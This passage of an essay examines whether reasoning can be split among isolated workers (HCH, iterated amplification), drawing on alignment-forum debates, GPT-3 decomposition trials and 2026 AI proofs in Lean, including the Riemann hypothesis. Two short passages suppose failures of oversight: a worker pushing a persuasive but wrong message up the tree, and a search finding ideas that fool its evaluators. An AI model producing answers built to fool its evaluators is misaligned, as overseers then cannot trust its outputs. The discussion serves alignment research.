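In one of Wentworth's examples, a business owner who doesn't know the law needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. Businesses have had a strong incentive to solve this problem for centuries. He doesn't deny that many problems divide well, as production lines show. But a tree solving a hard problem must divide many subproblems, and a single one that nobody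 can divide may stop it.

The researcher Wei Dai replied that economists usually blame the inefficiencies of organisations on people's different interests, whereas workers in HCH would all want the same thing and their labour would be free. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. People can also learn from prices what things cost others, which can be useful even when everyone has the same goal.

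Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, pointed to another difference. If every worker is a copy of the same model, developers can spend years designing one set of procedures and then use it everywhere, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted that this could help and said people should test it on human groups.

Wentworth also worries about persuasive mistakes. Suppose a worker ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some argument. If the argument is convincing, others will pass it up the tree whether or not it is correct. In an enormous tree, the most convincing of a vast number of such messages may reach the top. Any channel that lets Ben's concept spread would also spread these messages.

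The contract example shows that one well-informed person may do better than two, but not that one mind has to hold everything. The history of characters is evidence against that stronger claim. Wentworth can grant that groups of people make concepts and still doubt HCH, because its workers have even less opportunity to explain things to one another than employees do.

### Yudkowsky's workers and Christiano's replies

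In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky questions whether the workers would understand enough to invent advanced methods. He imagines workers who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing them all out. People who know no calculus can understand some second derivatives through metaphors such as acceleration, but Yudkowsky sees no metaphor that would let them design this method.

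He does not deny that a tree of workers could carry out the necessary computation. Ought describes how workers could simulate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They represent the tape as a list in which each entry holds a symbol and pointers to its neighbours. One worker looks at the current symbol, follows a rule to change it and passes the next entry to another worker. Since a suitable Turing machine can run any program, recursion with pointers is computationally universal.

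Yudkowsky compares such a worker to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". The worker's good intentions would have no effect on the result, because they wouldn't know what the machine was doing. Universality therefore refutes only the claim that no division works at all, while Yudkowsky's objection depends on the more plausible claim that no division works if every step has to make sense to the person who takes it.

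Christiano agreed that good workers don't guarantee a good system, and thought the disagreement was mainly about how far people can divide cognitive work. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that several people could share a theory that none of them knows in full. For example, a message could refer to "the theory that satisfies both A and B" when one worker knows what A is and another knows what B is. More generally, he argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise, since following formal rules takes longer than using intuition but leads to the same conclusions.

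The coset proof supports him up to a point. One worker can multiply both sides of h₁k = h₂r by an inverse, and another can check that h₁⁻¹h₂ lies in H. Each understands their own step and why it is valid. But they are using group axioms that somebody has already written down. Ben discovered that these were the right axioms to write down, and he had no formal rule for choosing them.

Christiano proposed searching for insights of that kind by having many workers each suggest an idea and others evaluate the suggestions. He acknowledged that a powerful search might find an idea that fools the evaluators instead of a good one, so a tree would need a secure way to evaluate ideas. In 2018 he hoped that people would demonstrate progress on dividing such tasks within a year or two, but he later said that progress had been much slower.

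The time each worker has also matters a great deal. One participant in the discussion thought that a long series of scientists with a week each might reproduce most intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to learn what the others have found. They doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do it. Another participant worried that catching up might take the whole week.

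Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels, in which everyone has one day and asks ten questions. He guessed that it could go roughly from no calculus to general relativity if it had pointers. That tree has about 1.1 billion workers, who together spend three million years. The questioner replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano's guess requires workers to contribute to a theory whose main tools none of them has mastered. He said that most people were less optimistic than he was.

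### Searching by brute force

Shah doubts that Harth should exclude brute force. He imagines a tree in which everyone asks two questions and the lowest workers are 99 levels below the top, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 workers, or about 10³⁰. At that size, he argues, the tree's reasoning need not look anything like one person's, and methods that seem absurdly wasteful become feasible.

Blind search would still fail. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10⁴⁴³ possible texts of 300 characters. If 10³⁰ workers tried one text each, they could cover every 20-character text but almost none of the 300-character ones.

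But people don't write at random. Suppose a worker who looks at several proofs about remainders has a one in a billion chance of thinking of the concept of a group within fifteen minutes. Among 10¹² workers, about a thousand would think of it, as long as they don't all make the same guess. The tree could compare the 10¹² suggestions by trying each on a thousand test problems, with a billion workers per problem. That would take about 10²⁴ workers, a millionth of the number in Shah's tree.

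This is a good reply to the objection that a worker with one candidate definition has no time to find out how useful it is, because a large enough tree can write the later proofs and measure how much the definition helps. It is also a better reply to Yudkowsky than the Turing machine argument, because suggesting a definition and trying to prove something with it are tasks that make sense to a person. But it depends on the chance that somebody has the right idea in fifteen minutes, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in 10⁴⁰, even Shah's tree would probably fail. Somebody also has to choose the test problems, and problems about remainders might favour a definition that works only for remainders.

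Nobody can run 10³⁰ workers, so a trained model would have to imitate them. Each round of iterated amplification adds a level to the tree that the model approximates, so Shah estimates that training would take 99 rounds if every imitation is perfect, and perhaps a hundred times as many if it isn't. Harth objects that a model can't imitate brute force. To answer the top question, it would have to find the winning definition without looking at 10¹² suggestions. It could do that only if it had learned a shortcut, and the size of the imaginary tree doesn't guarantee that one exists.

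### Concepts that training stores

Training could also solve the problem of sharing concepts. Suppose many workers in one round of iterated amplification use Ben's definitions, which take 900 characters and twelve minutes per worker. The model, X, may pick up the concept of a group by training on their answers. If it does, every copy of X would start the next round with that concept, and a question could mention cosets without defining them.

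The workers would still have no memory of other tasks within a round, but the model would carry what it had learned from one round to the next. Someone who relies on this can accept that short, isolated tasks aren't enough to make concepts. They need to reject only the stronger claims that one person must do the work or that no way of dividing it can succeed.

Training wouldn't necessarily store the concept. X learns to reproduce answers, and Ben's most convenient answer was that the batches never overlap. A model could learn thousands of such answers without learning what they have in common. It could also form a useful concept of its own that the human supervisor doesn't share. The supervisor would then have to learn the concept before checking an answer that relied on it, or go back to trusting results they didn't understand. Developers could teach the supervisors about groups between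 rounds, but then a team of people with ordinary memories would be doing part of the work.

Christiano offered AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, and a neural network learns to suggest those moves immediately, which improves the next search. A tree could likewise search slowly for good definitions while X learned to suggest them quickly. But Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who has won, and amplification has no such outside score. A proof assistant can provide such a score for proofs, but not for definitions.

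One could ask the model whether a way of dividing a question is good, and train it on its answer. Vaniver doubts that this is reliable, because the model would be using its way of thinking to judge that same way of thinking. It is much harder to find out which style of reasoning gives the best estimates in general than to find out how many golf balls fit into a Boeing 737. Counting how often a definition shortens later proofs would be a more independent test, but only for the kinds of problem that somebody had thought to include.

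## Trials of divided reasoning: relay programmers, lemma-writing provers and AI-made proofs

The arguments about HCH rest on guesses about what a person could think of in fifteen minutes. Ought and others have divided reasoning in practice, first among people and later among AI models. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had worked on for over a century. But if an AI system invents a concept while working on one problem for weeks and keeping all its notes, that doesn't show that workers limited to isolated fifteen-minute tasks could have invented it.

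### Relay programming and film reviews

Ought tried "relay programming" on puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each programmer worked on a puzzle briefly and left notes for the next. The website's first puzzle, for example, asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000. One programmer might note that adding the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 counts 15, 30, 45 and so on twice. The next could then subtract the multiples of 15:

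166,833 + 99,500 − 33,165 = 233,168.

The second programmer needs the note, but not the thinking that led to it.

A relay is easier than a tree of isolated workers, because everyone works on the same problem in turn and can read the earlier work. The puzzles also use familiar ideas such as multiples and primes, and each answer is a number that a computer can check. A team could solve many of them without inventing a new concept. A better test would use a puzzle that is hard to solve without a new definition. Researchers could then check whether any programmer wrote the definition down and whether later programmers used it.

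Ought's 2020 report *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* describes experiments with "factored evaluation", in which people judged structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Suppose an argument says that a reviewer liked a film, and quotes the words "a triumph of style". A judge who sees only this step will probably accept it. If the review said "a triumph of style over substance", the shortened quotation is misleading, but the judge may have no way to tell.

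These experiments are more about checking how an argument has been divided than about finding a way to divide it, since the argument exists before the judging starts. In that respect they are closer to Harth's version of debate than to HCH. Everybody also already knows what it means to like a film, so neither experiment could reveal much about making concepts, however well the participants did.

### What GPT-3 gained from smaller steps

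The research group EleutherAI ran similar trials with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In one, GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (4 × (3 + 5) − 2) × 3. It first saw ten examples. In one version these gave only the problem and the answer, and in the other they worked outwards from the innermost bracket:

(4 × (3 + 5) − 2) × 3 = (4 × 8 − 2) × 3 = (32 − 2) × 3 = 30 × 3 = 90.

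Another task used functions that each call the previous one twice. GPT-3 answered separate queries arranged as a tree. It listed the values it needed in one query, found them in further queries, and combined them in another.

| Task | Levels | Correct with steps | Correct without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% |
| Nested expressions | 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% |
| Nested expressions | 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% |
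| Branching functions | 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| Branching functions | 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Branching functions | 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Removing the steps therefore eliminated most of GPT-3's correct answers. Writing more text also gives a model more computation, so EleutherAI padded the short version with blank spaces to the same length. GPT-3 did even worse, which suggests that the steps themselves helped.

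The steps had to be reliable, though. A function at the third level needs two values from the second, and each of those needs two from the first, which makes seven evaluations. If GPT-3 got each one right 90 per cent of the time, it would get all seven right only 48 per cent of the time. In the nested expressions, 46 per cent of the answers at three levels had the wrong number of steps or contained something a program could not read, usually because of unbalanced brackets. The branching task also had confusing instructions. One worked example gives f(5) as 5 and then uses the correct value, 44.

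Decomposition made almost no difference to word problems from MathQA, which have five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 per cent, whether or not it saw worked solutions, and guessing would give 20 per cent. EleutherAI blamed errors in the data and "large conceptual leaps" that the solutions left out, such as recognising that a story about a train calls for distance = speed × time. Later models solve such problems easily, so the scores don't show what AI can do now. But smaller steps helped GPT-3 when the examples contained the rule for finding them, and not when it had to work out which calculation to do.

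### Long texts as variables

GPT-3 could read the whole expression at once, but a very long text may have to be divided just to be read. A recursive language model stores the text in a variable inside a small program. The model can then search the text, cut it into pieces and call itself on each piece, without reading all of it at once. The variable's name works like one of Ought's pointers.

Suppose a company has 1,000 letters from customers and wants to know how many complain about late deliveries. The model can split them into 100 batches of ten, have a copy of itself count the complaints in each batch, and add up the counts. This works if all the copies use the same definition of late. If some include parcels that arrived on the right day but after the promised hour, the total will mix two definitions, much as the agents writing an invoice program handled rounding differently.

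Now suppose the company wants to find pairs of letters that contradict each other. Of the 499,500 pairs, only 4,500 (about 0.9 per cent) have both letters in the same batch. The model could sort the letters by customer first, but only if it infers that contradictions are most likely between letters from the same person. Recursion lets the model carry out a good division of the text, but the top call still has to find one.

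The top call can also write a definition into a variable and pass it to every later call. This takes much less work than copying the definition into messages, as Ben had to do in the imaginary HCH tree. However, the method doesn't require the model to look for a definition, so the model could answer thousands of questions about the letters using only the categories it started with.

### Lemmas, libraries and Fermat's Last Theorem

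AI provers divide proofs in much the same way. A prover first breaks a theorem into lemmas and writes a placeholder for each proof (in Lean, the word "sorry"). Lean can then check that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them, and separate attempts can fill in the proofs. If the prover keeps a library of the lemmas it has proved, later attempts can reuse them.

Suppose a prover has shown that different batches of remainders modulo 7 never overlap. It can cite this lemma whenever remainders modulo 7 come up, but to store a result that also covers the symmetries of a triangle, it would need the concept of a group. A library of lemmas can therefore grow large without containing a new concept. Removing the library and measuring how much the prover's score falls would show how much repeated work the library saves, but not whether it contains new concepts, since lemmas in the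 old vocabulary could account for the entire drop.

In August 2026, a team at Anthropic set out to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean using its AI model Claude. Its system was based on Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. Claude agents worked in parallel for eleven days. They wrote the statements of the intermediate results, checked one another's statements, and proved them. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

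Checking the statements mattered because a false statement can make everything after it easy to prove, as happened in Tao's network. The checking also made the agents less isolated than workers in an HCH tree.

This was a hard test of divided work, but not of inventing concepts. Andrew Wiles had completed the proof in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor, so the agents could find the main ideas in the literature. They still had to state those ideas in a form Lean could use. Buzzard's trouble with localisations shows that this can take thought, and that textbook definitions aren't always suitable. The project is good evidence that many agents can share the writing of precise interfaces when somebody has already found the concepts.

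### New theorems from old concepts

AI systems also proved many new theorems in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Timothy Gowers observed that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought no human should get the credit for the solution.

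On 6 October, OpenAI announced 377 more results. The most important concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros have real part ½, except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that their real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1. This weaker result is enough to prove most of the consequences mathematicians wanted from the full hypothesis.

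Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof found hidden connections between old concepts and needed no new ones, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly relied on, called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This weakens the case that the hardest problems always require a new concept. But seeing that old ideas fit together is also hard to divide, as the engineers at Kasper found when they missed a connection between familiar parts.

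Most of OpenAI's 377 results came from a single prompt each, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a newsletter that summarises Quanta's reporting. That suggests people gave the model little guidance. The tasks may still have been long, because a model can work for a long time on one prompt.

Anthropic published a more detailed record of how one of its results came about. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but Anthropic reports that the attempt unexpectedly produced a new theorem about the zeros. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Claude with the argument and Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

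The paper combines known tools from different fields. Besides a formula that links the zeros to the primes, it uses Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem about expressions such as 2xy. One can write

2xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x − y)²,

with one positive and one negative square. There are many other ways to write 2xy using two independent squares, but one always has a positive coefficient and the other a negative one. The numbers of positive and negative squares therefore make a good interface, because they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. James Joseph Sylvester had supplied this interface long before Claude found a new use for it.

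Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a coordinator that launched agents sixty times. Claude wrote this account from the logs, and nobody edited it, so it is not an independent history. In an annotated record of one agent, also from Anthropic, the agent keeps its working notes and drafts in files, and other Claude agents act as referees.

This resembles a research group with a shared memory more than an HCH tree. The record also leaves out the model's private reasoning and shows only how long each pause lasted. An agent might have had the decisive idea by combining short reports from several others, or in one long stretch of thought. These possibilities have very different implications for factored cognition, and a record of messages and files may not show which occurred.

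### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The proof also covers the generalised version, which makes the same claim about Dirichlet's L(s, χ) for every character χ. The formal statement takes only a few lines because Mathlib already contained the concept of a character, which mathematicians had taken ninety years to refine.

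*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, divides the argument into fourteen components. The most important boundary lies between arithmetic and analysis. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

G(y) = the sum of Λ(n)(y/n − 1) over all n up to y, − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. When y = 4, the sum is log 2 + (log 3)/3, and G(4) is about 1.82. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within roughly 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84.

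A zero with real part β greater than ½ would add a wave to G(y) whose height grows like yᵝ. Since a wave rises as well as falls, it would eventually exceed any upper bound that grows more slowly, so the proof only has to establish an upper bound. For every small ε, it finds combinations of sums like G that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout a range from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. A zero to the right of ½ would make this impossible. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so all the zeros in question must lie exactly on the line.

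The ceiling is an excellent interface. Lean can check the analytic part by assuming the ceiling, so someone can understand that part without knowing the arithmetic. But nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling.

Alpöge describes that part as a descendant of an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting each repeated root as many times as it occurs. If someone can build one that has every solution of some equation as a root ten times over, the equation has at most 100 solutions. Derivatives can be used to recognise repeated roots. For example, (x − 1)² and its derivative 2(x − 1) are both zero at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear what could take the place of repeated roots.

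The answer involved theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was combining two ideas from a toy problem and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. They then considered applying theta lifts one after another, each imitating one repetition of a root. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

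This is the best evidence so far that a model can take at least part of a conceptual step. Alpöge chose the setting, but by his account Claude found much of what made it work. It is harder to judge how new the concepts were. Torres notes that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest builds tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. It is not yet clear whether a long chain of theta lifts is a concept that other people can use or a clever use of one they already had.

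Experts told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't make sense of Alpöge's outline. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's human-readable account, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Lean let people rely on the theorem within a day, but those who want to reuse its ideas still need somebody to find definitions they can understand.

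The proof's history gives little support for working in short, isolated tasks. Torres describes an expert guiding the model through months of repeated work, and to Quanta Magazine the result seemed to require that expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November, begins with an argument that OpenAI had just announced. So the proof came from a long collaboration and an exchange of published results between rival companies, much as Markov and Samuel built on published work.

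### Thousands of small edits and one rewrite

The week after the Riemann proof allowed an unplanned comparison of small tasks with a larger reorganisation. The original library had 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, the longest chain of dependencies was 203 files long. Volunteers from the Lean community, many of them using AI, began to shorten this chain. They could work in parallel because Lean checked whether each change preserved the proof.

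Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, followed the number of lines:

| Version | Date | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after community edits | 26 November | 13,737,791 |
| Rewritten, readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 |
| Readable edition after community edits | 27 November | 480,238 |

The community's edits removed about a fifth of the original. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, produced a rewrite 29 times shorter than what remained. The volunteers switched to this edition and merged more than 2,000 further changes, but it did not get shorter. The number of definitions and lemmas that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye concluded that the effort was stuck in a local minimum, where small changes help little and progress requires a bigger step.

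According to Jay, Sernau said that part of the method was to unroll the definitions into a long, flat proof, look for simplifications, and then roll the proof up again into new definitions. This allowed simplifications across the boundaries between modules.

For example, suppose one module converts every distance from miles to kilometres, and another converts them back. Someone who sees only one module can't delete its conversion, because the other module is written to work with it. Someone who sees both can tell that neither conversion is needed. The interfaces let people work on each module separately, but they also hide that both conversions are unnecessary.

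This is the clearest case in 2026 of small, local improvements falling short of a reorganisation. Like the flaw in Parnas's index program, it suggests that good interfaces make later work local, but that people may have to look at the details those interfaces hide to find better ones.

There are several reasons for caution, however. Anthropic had far more computing power than the volunteers, and Sernau did not reveal the full method. Some of the saving came from new mathematics, including an argument that removed everything related to Vandiver's conjecture. The original was probably wasteful too. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary. Two days is also a short time to go without progress.

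The rewrite also doesn't show that one mind had to do it. Claude wrote all the new Lean code and documentation, while people gave direction and advice. Nobody could take in millions of lines at once, so Sernau and Claude must have divided the work. The important difference may be that they could choose which boundaries to remove, while a volunteer making one small edit had to leave most of them in place. Jay quotes a developer who claimed to be about 70 per cent through a separate short version, in 35,000 lines, using a single AI agent. If that is accurate, a large team wasn't necessary either.

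According to McBurnett, Tao especially values canonicalisation, his term for giving a theorem its "right proof rather than its first proof". This had barely begun for the Riemann hypothesis by the end of November. Dehaye pointed out that the rewritten proof relies at one point on a positive number it never computes, and thought something was still missing there. Dehaye also asked knowledgeable mathematicians to join the discussion of a related definition, which the community was about to settle by historical precedent. Lean could check a proof using either definition, but people still had to decide which one to build on.
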